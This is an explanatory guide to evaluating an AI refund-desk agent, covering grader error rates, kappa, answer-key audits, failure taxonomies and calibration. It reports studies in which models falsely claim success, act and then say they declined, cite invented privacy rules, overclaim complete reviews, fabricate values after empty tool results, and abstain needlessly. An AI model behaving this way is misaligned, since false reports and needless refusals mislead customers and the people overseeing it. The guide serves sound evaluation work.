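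The averages also hide differences between domains. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of retail trials and 50% of booking trials. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 69% of retail trials and 8% of car insurance trials.

Li and colleagues then sorted the failed trials into four types:

| Type of failure | What happened | Average of 14 models | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | A tool returned an error, a precondition failed or a lookup found nothing, and the model didn't recover. | 79.9% | 96.4% |
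| Wrong state update | The model changed a record successfully, but the result was wrong. | 10.3% | 2.0% |
| Incomplete resolution | The model left the user with an unfinished or contradictory answer. | 7.0% | 0.8% |
| No state-changing action | The model found the information and never made the required change. | 2.9% | 0.8% |

In a typical tool failure, a bank employee with read-only access to a system asked for permission to edit records. The tool returned an error because he already had some access, but the model told him it had updated his access. In one of the wrong updates, an insurance customer had already received two payment extensions in twelve months, the maximum. The model looked this up and granted a third anyway, without encountering an error.

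The 79.9% probably overstates how often tools were the real problem. The researchers applied their rules in a fixed order, starting with tool errors, so a trial in which a lookup failed and the model also changed the wrong record counts as a tool failure. They describe the types as observable signs, not causes.

A failed trial can look successful in the transcript, which matters when designing a grader. Of 79,853 failed trials by 12 models, 84.9% ended cleanly, meaning that the model's last message contained the marker for a finished job and didn't ask a question. In 80.9%, the model had also used a tool that changes records, and in 67.2% the last tool response showed no error either. The database comparison found a wrong value in 78% of the failures and an unintended extra change in 43%.

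A grader that passed every trial with a clean ending would have passed about 85% of these failures. Some of those clean endings may have been refusals rather than false claims of success.

Thinkingbox has the opposite gap. In the 477 cases without a rubric, a model could make the right change, tell the user something false about it, and still pass. For example, a model could correctly refund $40 but tell the customer it refunded $60, so the shop should check what the model tells the customer in every case. Li and colleagues also left out workflows with more than one defensible outcome, and their simulated customers were always cooperative. Real refund requests will include ambiguous cases and uncooperative customers.

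### Measuring how often a grader is wrong

To check a grader, the shop needs verdicts it trusts more than the grader's. Two clerks independently label a sample of trials without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the supervisor settles disagreements as before. Before comparing the grader's verdicts with these labels, the shop checks how often the clerks agreed. If they often differed, the criteria are unclear, and there is little point in testing whether a model judge can apply them.

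The raw share of agreement flatters everyone when most trials succeed. Two clerks who each passed 90% of trials at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Li and colleagues used this method to check their simulated customers, who could spoil a trial by making something up. Two model judges examined 19,390 of the customers' messages and flagged 6.3% as containing an unsupported claim. Two people then labelled 120 of the messages, half of them flagged and half not. They agreed on 114, or 95%. Chance would have produced about 62% agreement, so κ = (0.95 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.87. Both people accepted all 60 messages the judges had cleared. Of the 60 flagged messages, one person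 confirmed 32 and the other 30. The judges agreed with the final human labels on 78% of the messages overall, but nearly all of the disagreements were over flagged messages, which the overall figure doesn't show.

The shop needs two error rates for a grader of trials. The false-pass rate is the share of truly failed trials that the grader passes. The false-fail rate is the share of truly successful trials that it fails.

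Suppose a model judge grades the refund desk. The shop refines the judge's instructions on the 50 chosen cases set aside for adjustments, then measures the judge's mistakes on the 200 random ones. Kirgis and colleagues also advise testing a rubric on trials that were not used to develop it. Five trials of each random case produce 1,000 verdicts, of which 920 are passes and 80 are fails. The clerks label all 80 fails and a random 200 of the passes.

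| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 920 | 80 |
| Labelled by clerks | 200 | 80 |
| Of these, truly failed | 9 | 62 |
| Estimated true failures among all trials | 41 | 62 |
| Estimated true successes among all trials | 879 | 18 |

The judge passed 41 of about 103 true failures, a false-pass rate of about 40%, and failed 18 of about 897 true successes, a false-fail rate of about 2%. This table is easy to misread because only 4.5% of the judge's passes are wrong, yet those wrong passes include two-fifths of the model's failures.

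### Correcting the pass rate

The pass rate that the judge reports mixes true successes that it passed with failures that it should have caught:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

Say the judge now passes 186 of the 200 held-out random cases, or 93%. The corrected rate is (0.93 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40 − 0.02) = 0.53 / 0.58, or about 91%. At 10,000 requests a month, the correction raises the estimated number of mistakes from 700 to about 860.

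The correction also makes the result less certain. Dividing by 0.58 widens the margin of error from about 3.5 points to about 6. The false-pass rate is also an estimate, based on only nine wrong passes, and the labels are consistent with anything from about 26% to 55%. That uncertainty alone could put the corrected figure anywhere between 88% and 93%. The true range is somewhat wider, because repeated trials of one case tend to fail together and so provide less information than the same number of separate cases would.

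If the shop wants a more precise estimate, labeling more of the passed trials would help more than running more trials. A judge that makes fewer mistakes would help even more. As the judge's two error rates approach a total of 100%, the denominator approaches zero and the verdicts become uninformative.

The formula holds only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new trials as on the labelled ones. A new version of the model may fail in ways that the judge is worse at spotting, so the shop should label a fresh sample whenever it changes the model, the rubric or the judge. The formula also corrects only the average and doesn't identify which passes were wrong, so the shop still can't study those failures. I expect a program that checks the payment records would find most of the failures this judge misses, and the shop should try that before it relies on the formula.

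### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

Even a grader that applies the answer key perfectly will give wrong verdicts if the key is wrong. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed the τ-bench tasks by hand. In one airline task, the policy allows a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after the customer has changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wants to do neither, but the key requires a $150 certificate, so a model that follows the policy fails. Other tasks were unclear. In one, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the key accepts only one.

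According to Rabanser and colleagues, this audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that these errors capped airline scores at roughly 70%. After they corrected the answer keys and clarified the instructions, GPT-5's score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1%. GPT-5 went from the weakest of the three models they tested to the strongest. Some of the gain may come from the clearer instructions, which made the tasks easier as well as fairer.

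Kirgis and colleagues audited the same 50 tasks before they knew of the Amazon results and found 25 faulty: nine had answer keys that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks (a kappa of about 0.64), so even careful people can disagree about whether a task is faulty. Model judges flagged more tasks than the researchers did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the researchers' 25, so it is better suited to listing tasks for people to check than to deciding which ones to delete.

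Wrong keys also distort measurements of the model's confidence. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its answer in each of 100 refund cases and gets 90 of them right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If 20 of the keys are wrong, spread evenly over the cases, the grader will reject about 18 of the right answers, and the measured success rate will be 72%. The wrong keys alone make the model look overconfident by 18 points.

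The τ-bench results show the same effect. On Princeton's *Benchmark* pages, the 13 agents' calibration scores run from 0.29 to 0.74 for all 50 airline tasks and from 0.39 to 0.93 for the 26 clean tasks. A score of 1 means that stated confidence matches actual success. The best accuracy rises from 58.8% on all 50 tasks to 83.1% on the clean ones. A shop that trusted the scores for all 50 tasks might send its clerks many requests that the model had handled correctly.

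This effect also suggests where to look for errors in the answer key. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected edition of a benchmark of questions about documents, started with the questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on, because errors in the key concentrate there. This search finds errors efficiently, but it can't show how common they are overall. It also misses any wrong key that matches the system's wrong answer, so its corrections tend to raise the score. The refund desk should have a supervisor recheck every case that the model failed with high confidence, plus 50 cases drawn at random, regardless of verdict.

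## Classifying failures by what the user or reviewer would see

The graders give the refund desk a list of failed trials. To decide how much each failure matters, the shop also has to know what a customer or clerk would have noticed. If the model declines to refund the cracked kettle and passes the request to a clerk, the failure wastes a few minutes. If it tells the customer that the money is on its way and never sends it, the shop finds out when she writes again, perhaps two weeks later.

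### Crossing the result with the model's account of it

The shop gives every trial two labels, one for the result in the records and one for what the model told the customer or clerk. A result is "right" if the records match the correct outcome, even when that outcome is no payment. It is "wrong" if the model changed something it should have left alone or made a required change incorrectly. It is "not attempted" if the case required an action and the model took none.

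| Result | Model claimed success | Model flagged doubt | Model declined | Model escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct work | Correct work that costs a check | Justified abstention or correct refusal | Justified escalation |
| Wrong | Unflagged error or false success | Flagged error | Action followed by a false denial | Error handed to a clerk |
| Not attempted | False success | Unfinished work with a warning | Needless abstention | Needless escalation |

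The model's account of what it did is true in an unflagged error and false in a false success. If the model refunds $100 for a $40 kettle and tells the customer to expect $100, it has made an unflagged error. If it tells her to expect $40 but the payment system has no record of that refund, that is a false success. These labels describe how a failure looked from outside, unlike Thinkingbox's failure types, which describe where the work went wrong.

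Some trials end without a clear statement. The shop should label these by what a reasonable reader would conclude, so a closed ticket with no message counts as a claim of success. Whoever labels the message should do it before looking at the result, because a vague sentence reads differently once you know the payment failed.

Each failure also gets a severity label and a reversibility label. People often disagree about severity. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, two people gave the same damage rating 71% of the time, and a model judge matched the reference rating 64% of the time. The refund desk can avoid much of this disagreement by basing severity on amounts: under $50, $50 to $500, and above $500 or any leak of personal data. For reversibility, it can record whether a clerk can undo the mistake alone, needs the customer's cooperation, or can't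 undo it.

Severity should reflect what the model tried to do, even if something stopped it. In one simulated test, three models attempted a $5,000,000 bank transfer that they should have refused, and it failed only because the account didn't hold enough money. A grader that looked at the final balance would have found no damage.

### Declining for good and bad reasons

That test comes from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which contains 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is ready to carry out. The other has a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records. A model passes a pair only if it carries out the first task and refuses or asks a question on the altered one. A model that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. The refund desk's 20 pairs of intact and incomplete requests work the same way.

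Liu and colleagues ran 17 models once on each task. The two best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, each passed about 59% of the pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted on 90.5% of the sound tasks and held back on 65.4% of the altered ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 acted on 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. At a refund desk, Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably make more bad payments, and Claude Opus 4.7 would leave more ordinary requests to the clerks. Both models are now out of date, but their tied scores show why a shop should report results for sound and altered tasks separately.

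On the altered tasks, the models declined and explained why in 59.9% of trials. In 19.7%, they went ahead without a warning. In 17.8%, they took no harmful action but never told the user that they had declined, so the user may have thought the job was done. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 trials, the model acted and then reported that it had declined. Liu and colleagues rank this as the most dangerous failure, since the user has no reason to look for damage.

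A refusal under the shop's own policy is a completed task, not an abstention. When the model refuses to refund a coat after 70 days, it has applied a rule, and counting that as abstention would overstate how often the model abstains. A refusal caused by the model supplier's safety rules differs from both, because neither more information nor a better lookup will change it.

| Reason for not acting | At the refund desk | How to count it |
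|---|---|---|
| A necessary fact is missing. | The photo file is empty, and the model asks for another photo. | Justified abstention |
| The model is unsure, although the file settles the matter. | The photo shows the crack, and the model asks for another photo. | Needless abstention |
| The shop's policy forbids the payment. | The customer returned the coat after 70 days. | Correct refusal |
| The model cites a rule that doesn't exist. | The order lookup returned nothing, and the model blames privacy rules. | False refusal, with a tool to repair |
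| The supplier's safety rules block the request. | The customer is returning a hunting knife, and the model won't discuss weapons. | Supplier refusal |

Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, tested how often models cite made-up rules to explain missing answers. She had tools return empty or garbled data without reporting an error, then looked at the explanations four older models gave. With a neutral prompt, one of 396 responses cited a policy or restriction that didn't exist. After she added standard wording about protecting privacy and security, 15 of 380 did (about 4%), including nine about medical records. These numbers are small, but a false refusal hides the underlying fault. A clerk who reads that the model can't open an order for privacy reasons will assume everything is working, and the order lookup may stay broken for weeks.

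Graders can also mistake a true reason for refusing for a false one. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found that a third of their test questions asked for something the model's tool wasn't built to supply, so a model that refused for that reason was telling the truth. A model judge labelled some of these refusals as invented excuses, and a person who checked ten of those labels rejected all ten. A grader needs the list of the model's tools and the rules the model works under before calling a refusal false.

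### Building categories of causes from transcripts

The shop can define the grid in advance, but someone has to read the transcripts to learn why its trials failed. Anthropic defines a transcript as the complete record of a trial, including tool calls and intermediate results.

*Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) recommends that a person who knows the job, here a clerk, begin with plain notes on what went wrong. She should annotate at least 30 transcripts before she looks at any suggestions from a model, and note the first failure in each, because early mistakes cause later ones. In *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), 63% of step failures across 450 test cases came from a problem in an earlier step.

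Suppose a customer has bought two kettles, one of them recently. The model opens the older order, finds that it is 70 days old, refuses the refund under the 30-day rule and closes the ticket. A list of everything wrong with this trial would be long and mostly useless, so the clerk writes "picked one of two matching orders without asking", which shows what to fix. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates the same pattern with a planning error that leads to four visible defects.

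A model may misread an order number and then correct itself, so the earliest mistake isn't always the one that causes the failure. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for every mistake in each failed transcript, then picked the earliest one from which the agent never recovered. This took 20 to 24 minutes per transcript, or 62.5 hours for 170. At 20 minutes each, a clerk would need most of a working week to review 100 failed refunds.

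Next, the clerk groups notes that have the same cause. Barke and colleagues ended up with nine categories. Four of them need different repairs but could look identical to a customer who hears only that the agent couldn't help. The agent may have lacked information, had no tool for the request, run into a safety block, or lost its connection to a system.

Two people then label the same sample with the draft categories. The shop again measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, because most categories don't apply to most transcripts, so raw agreement would be high even by chance. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a model and human annotators agreed on 88% of yes-or-no decisions about 17 kinds of error, but kappa was only 0.54. Barke and colleagues reached an average kappa of 0.89 among three annotators on 30 transcripts. If two clerks often disagree about a category, the shop should rewrite its definition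 and try again on new transcripts. All of these transcripts should come from the 250 cases the shop set aside for adjustments.

A model can speed up the labelling. *Failure as a Process* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to draft labels with supporting evidence for 1,794 transcripts, which contained more than 63,000 steps in total. Two people then read each complete transcript and made the final decisions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. Some of it may come from both people starting with the same draft, so a team that copies the method should label a few transcripts without one.

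Guo and colleagues studied a customer-service agent whose metrics were chosen before its failure modes were identified. After a month, they found that 34% of the agent's failures were of a kind that the initial metrics didn't capture. They call it parameter hallucination, in which the agent fills in a value with the right format but the wrong content. At the refund desk, the agent could enter a genuine order number that belongs to somebody else, and checks that the field is complete and valid would all pass. Guo and colleagues concluded that a team should start with failure modes and derive its metrics from them.

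The 34% comes from one agent in one organisation, so other organisations shouldn't expect the same share. But it is a reason not to treat any list of categories as finished. Guo and colleagues built theirs from 523 transcripts that three people coded independently, and still added three subcategories during a four-month pilot.

### False reports of success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false successes in runs that other people had already graded. Some of the runs came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do errands in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. Some of the agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and automatic tests check what they did to the apps. These agents wrote a status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of those (75.8%) the status was "success".

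This figure is a share of failed runs, not of all runs. Advani left out two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish, along with 3,120 runs that ended without a status. The models were also old, with GPT-4o among the newest. In tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, eight newer models failed 1,730 of 9,876 customer-service runs. The last message reported success in 35.6% of these failures, reported failure in 43.5%, and was unclear in the rest. False successes therefore made up about 6% of all runs. The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning often contained an argument that an action should have worked instead of a check of whether it had.

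On tau2-bench, a program assigned the labels by searching the last message for phrases such as "has been processed". A person checked a sample of 200 labels and agreed with 91.5% of them. The method could count a run as a false success if the model truthfully reported one change but missed another, or if the benchmark's answer key was wrong.

Advani then tested whether five model judges could tell false successes from real ones. He measured this by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, even when given the full task specification. The judges treated confident language as evidence of completion. They also gave honest failures higher failure ratings than false successes, so anyone who picked a model by these ratings could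 end up with the one whose failures were hardest to detect. On AppWorld, where the agents write no closing message, the best AUROC was 0.54.

A simple statistical classifier trained on the words of graded runs did better. If people could check 10% of the runs, the classifier would send them 72% of the false successes, while the best judge would send them 13%. However, half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms, and its accuracy fell sharply when Advani trained it on airline requests and applied it to retail requests, or the reverse.

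Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, studied a similar failure in computer-aided design, where a model writes code that builds a mechanical part, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes. They define

silent-failure rate = Pr[v ∧ d ∧ ¬pass]

where

- v means that the part is a valid solid that displays properly,
- d means that the model declared it done, and
- ¬pass means that at least one measurement is outside the tolerance.

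Four models tried 13 tasks three times each, for 156 attempts. When they worked in a single step without any measurements, they declared 153 parts done. Of these, 98 were correct, 22 were silent failures (14.1% of all attempts), and 33 weren't valid solids. The formula excludes the invalid solids because an engineer would notice them at once. Advani's definition would include them, which makes 55 false claims among 56 failed attempts, or 98%. Because the same attempts can give a rate of 14% or 98%, a buyer comparing suppliers' figures has to ask what each supplier counted and divided by.

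Rodrigues and colleagues then let the models revise their parts, but required them to receive measurements of the final version before declaring it done. Silent failures fell to 5 of 156 (3.2%), and the share of "done" claims that were true rose from 64% to 96%. To find out what had helped, they ran the models again with the same measurements but let them declare a part done without waiting for those of the final version. This produced 14 silent failures, and only 68% of the claims were true. Chance could just about explain the difference in silent failures (p = 0.056), but not the difference in true claims. For the refund desk, the equivalent rule is that the model can't close a ticket until it has read the payment record back.

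There were only a few tasks, and one of them, an L-shaped bracket with an ambiguous description, produced 13 of the 31 silent failures across the main conditions. The researchers' grader had also been too lenient. When they made it stricter, 18 of 519 verdicts changed from pass to fail, and 17 of those were silent failures.

### Unread files and missing data

It is harder to check whether a model has read everything it was supposed to read than whether a payment exists. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five review jobs, such as checking a payments service before its release. The files for each job fitted into every model's working memory. The researchers compared each final report with the log of what the model's tools had returned, and counted a file as read if the log contained even one line unique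 to that file.

Even by this lenient standard, the models left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The report claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, omitted the gap in 213, and disclosed it in 152. Four out of five incomplete reviews were therefore misleading. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews on security grounds, so Smyth and colleagues judged it only on the other two jobs.

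The researchers had planted defects in the files to measure how many would be missed when a review was incomplete. Runs that read every file missed 32% of the defects, and runs that falsely claimed to have done so missed 58%. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most, 77%, but their readers knew that somebody still had to check the remaining files. When the researchers required six of the models to delegate part of the work to helper agents, the models covered more files, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

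Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, though they didn't test this. They designed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% therefore applies to long and tedious reviews, not to a refund request with three documents. A closer match at the shop is a model assuring a customer with 40 earlier messages that it has reviewed her full history. Inaccurate self-reports also occur outside benchmarks, and according to Smyth and colleagues, they made up about 23% of the misalignment episodes in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*.

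Sethi and colleagues studied what a model does when it makes the right lookup but the tool returns nothing usable. Their main analysis covers 688 questions about invented records, such as a bank balance, and most of it uses Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value the tool had not supplied or made up a reason for withholding one. The rate was 10% with a neutral prompt, 14% with a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's result, and 25% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents.

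Nearly all of the variation depended on whether the tool had reported an error. When it had, the model given the 14% prompt was never dishonest. When the tool reported "ok" but returned a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]", the same model was dishonest 45% of the time. Only one of 5,111 responses gave a value with a warning, so a reviewer who relied on the model to flag doubtful values would have caught almost none of them.

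The researchers then added a short instruction telling the model to write a line marking the lookup as OK or FAILED before answering. The instruction listed what counts as a failure, including empty results and unreadable text. Dishonest answers fell from 97 of 688 (14.1%) to 6 (0.9%). When instructions told the model to verify the result but gave it no status to report, the rate was still at least 4.5%.

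This fix is easy to make, and the refund desk should try it. But every lookup in the benchmark failed, so a model that wrote FAILED each time would have had a perfect score. The shop also needs to run the instruction on ordinary requests and count how often the model reports a failure after a lookup that worked. The judge came from the same model family as the main model, and the check on the judge's labels covered only 30 answers. Sethi and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, having the surrounding software turn an empty result into an explicit error before passing it to the model. This repair wouldn't depend on the model's honesty.

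### One refund request, four failure styles

Suppose that the cracked kettle came in a $100 order together with a toaster that works. The right result is a refund of $40. Clerks cost the shop $30 an hour, and the model fails in one of four ways:

| Style | What the model does | What happens next | Cost to the shop | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | It writes that it can't settle the request and passes it to a clerk. | The clerk handles it from the beginning in 8 minutes. | $4 | Yes |
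| Flagged | It prepares a refund of $100, notes that the toaster may not belong in it, and waits. | The clerk corrects the amount in 3 minutes. | $1.50 | Yes |
| Unflagged | It pays $100 and tells the customer to expect $100. | Nobody notices, and the customer keeps the extra $60. | $60 | Only if the customer cooperates |
| False success | It tells the customer that $40 is on its way and pays nothing. | She writes again after ten days. A clerk spends 15 minutes on it and sends a $10 voucher. | $17.50 | The payment is, but the delay isn't |

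The flagged error is the cheapest because the payment waits for the clerk. If the model had paid first and noted the possible error afterward, the shop would probably still have lost the $60. The false success costs less than the unflagged error here because the shop owed the $40 anyway. If the other item had been a $5 tea towel, the false success would have cost more.

The two expensive failures also need different checks. A nightly script that compares the model's messages with the payment records would find the false success within a day, and a clerk could send the $40 before the customer noticed. The script would miss the unflagged error, because the message and the payment both show $100. To catch that error, the shop has to check the amount itself, for instance by holding any refund larger than the price of the item the customer complained about.

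## Measuring whether the model's stated uncertainty is informative

Warnings save the shop money only if they fall mainly on the requests the model gets wrong. A model that flags a tenth of its work at random will flag about a tenth of its mistakes, and the clerks could do as well by checking a random tenth of the requests. The shop therefore has to give the model a way to express doubt during the test, then compare those doubts with the graders' verdicts.

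### Four ways to let a model express doubt

| Method | At the refund desk | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option to abstain | The instructions let the model write "I don't know" and pay nothing. | Almost none | The shop gets a yes or a no, and can adjust the model's caution only by rewording the instructions. |
| Fixed choice of action | The model picks one of four actions: answer, ask the customer, abstain or escalate. | Somebody has to decide the right action for every case. | Some cases have more than one acceptable action. |
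| Stated confidence | Before it pays, the model gives the chance that its decision is right. | A few words per case | Models tend to use only a few values. |
| Agreement across samples | The model decides the same request five times, and the shop counts how many decisions match. | About five times the price | It misses a mistake that the model makes every time. |

Models can differ widely in how often they abstain when given the option. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told three models to write "I don't know" if they truly didn't know the answer to a factual question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, answered 0.2%. If a shop switched models and kept its old instructions, the new model could send nearly every request back to the clerks.

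If the model expresses doubt in free text, somebody also has to define what counts as abstaining. The judge in *TRAPSBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics questions about videos, treats "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer. Other benchmarks count caveats as abstention. *TRAPSBench*'s stricter rule suits a refund desk, because a model that expresses doubt while issuing a $40 refund has still paid out the money. Having the model choose from a fixed list of actions avoids the problem, because a program can check whether it picked the right one.

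To measure agreement, the shop groups the sampled decisions by meaning, so that "$40 to the card" and "forty dollars back to the original card" count as the same decision. If pⱼ is the share of samples in group j, a common measure is semantic entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ pⱼ × ln pⱼ

Five identical decisions have an entropy of 0. Four refunds of $40 and one of $100 have an entropy of −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or about 0.50.

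The extra samples can be worth generating. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared signals for choosing which answers to withhold, withholding the same number with each, across nine combinations of model and question set. On average, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong when they were chosen using the probability that the model had assigned to its own words, compared with 85% when they were chosen using semantic entropy. Word probabilities take less computation, but many suppliers don't release them.

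However, checking whether samples agree won't catch a mistake the model makes consistently. In about a fifth of the Thinkingbox cases, Claude Opus 5 failed every time, and where it made the same mistake each time, the samples would have agreed perfectly.

### "The record cannot settle this" and "I am not sure"

If the photo file for the broken lamp is empty, the model is right to answer that nobody could settle the claim from it, and it can be very confident in that answer. If the photo instead shows a line that might be a crack or a reflection, the model may be unsure, though a clerk could probably tell. The model should pay nothing in either case, but it should ask the customer about the empty file and send the unclear photo to a clerk.

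Low confidence is a poor way to detect a question that can't be answered, such as one about an empty file. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five small models on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions and computed confidence from their word probabilities. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, but it separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. On real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false premise, the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.58, and the models answered the flawed questions as fluently as the sound ones.

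Telling a model to check the premise didn't fix this, because the model also challenged sound premises, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. A classifier that used the models' internal states did better on the Reddit questions, scoring 0.69 to 0.73, but a company using a supplier's model usually can't access those states.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models to give the reason for abstaining. For each of more than 3,500 questions, a model could answer, write "Data Uncertain" if the question was flawed, or write "Model Uncertain" if the answer was beyond it. On questions that needed knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72% at recognising flawed questions and 29% at recognising when the answer was beyond it. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of relevant questions a model catches with the share of its labels that are right. Under the paper's version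 of the formula, a model that called every question flawed would score 67%, only five points below Gemini 3 Flash.

Asking for the reason didn't reduce accuracy compared with a plain option to abstain. The refund desk can therefore ask the model which necessary fact, if any, is missing from the file and how likely its decision is to be right. The desk tests the answers about missing facts on the 20 pairs of intact and incomplete requests, where a grader can check whether the model named the fact the shop removed. It tests the stated confidence on the random cases.

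### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct results. To measure it, the shop sorts trials into bins by stated confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares each bin's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

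Here n_b is the number of trials in the bin and N is the total. A score of 0 is perfect.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks successes above failures. Its usual measure is AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(success ranks higher) + ½ × P(tie)

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated confidence pᵢ and the result cᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

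Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

Lower is better. Now suppose two models each handle the same ten refund requests and get eight right:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on its 8 successes | 80% each | 60% each |
| Confidence on its 2 failures | 80% each | 50% each |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.42 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.178 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the two failures. Model B badly understates how often it succeeds, but a clerk who checked every output it rated at 50% would find both of its mistakes. The Brier score is slightly better for model A because it combines calibration with discrimination.

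The shop can use cases set aside for adjustments to build a table that converts model B's 60% to nearly 100% and its 50% to nearly 0%. No table can help model A, because it gives the same number every time. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration when choosing a model for the refund desk. Princeton's researchers found that calibration had improved across model generations but discrimination had not reliably improved, so the shop can't assume that a newer model discriminates well.

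A Brier score also needs to be compared with a baseline. If a model is right 90% of the time, stating 90% confidence on every request gives a Brier score of 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²). A supplier that advertises a score of 0.09 for such a model may be selling confidence figures that contain no information about individual requests.

All of these measures can vary by subject. On multiple-choice questions, Zong and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's calibration error was about 0.1 in economics and more than 0.4 in law and engineering. The refund desk should at least measure gift-card requests separately. It will also need many failures to get a precise estimate. With 20 failures among 200 cases, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way. The desk also has to repeat the measurement for each new model version, because Zhang and colleagues found that training a model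 for accuracy often weakened its confidence signals.

### Forcing a guess after the model abstains

When a model abstains, a test normally doesn't reveal whether its answer would have been right. Zong and colleagues fill this gap with a test in two stages. The model first answers or abstains, and if it abstains, it must then give its best guess. Grading the guesses along with the answers gives two rates:

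- share of errors intercepted = would-be errors on which the model abstained / all would-be errors
- share of correct answers withheld = would-be correct answers on which it abstained / all would-be correct answers

The first rate minus the second is 1 for perfect abstention. If abstention has nothing to do with correctness, the difference is 0.

Suppose the refund desk runs this test on the 200 random cases set aside for adjustments. The model makes its guesses in the test copy of the payment system, so no money moves.

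| | Would be right | Would be wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decided | 164 | 6 | 170 |
| Model abstained | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The model withheld 14 of its 20 wrong decisions (70%) and 16 of its 180 correct ones (9%), a difference of 61 percentage points. If it had withheld 30 decisions at random, about 3 would have been wrong and about 27 correct, or 15% of each group.

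Random abstention would still have cut wrong decisions from 20 to 17. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that methods should be compared at the same share of questions answered. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model gives far fewer wrong answers overall, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% where its confidence was highest.

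I-CALM itself is a prompt that tries to improve abstention without retraining. It asks for a stated confidence and offers 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. It also lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Zong and colleagues compared it with plain permission to abstain and with a cut-off on stated confidence, which they set so that each model answered as many questions as it did under I-CALM. The test used 14,267 factual questions, many of them obscure:

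| Model | Method | Answered | Wrong among answered | Errors intercepted | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Permission | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | Cut-off | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 17.8% |
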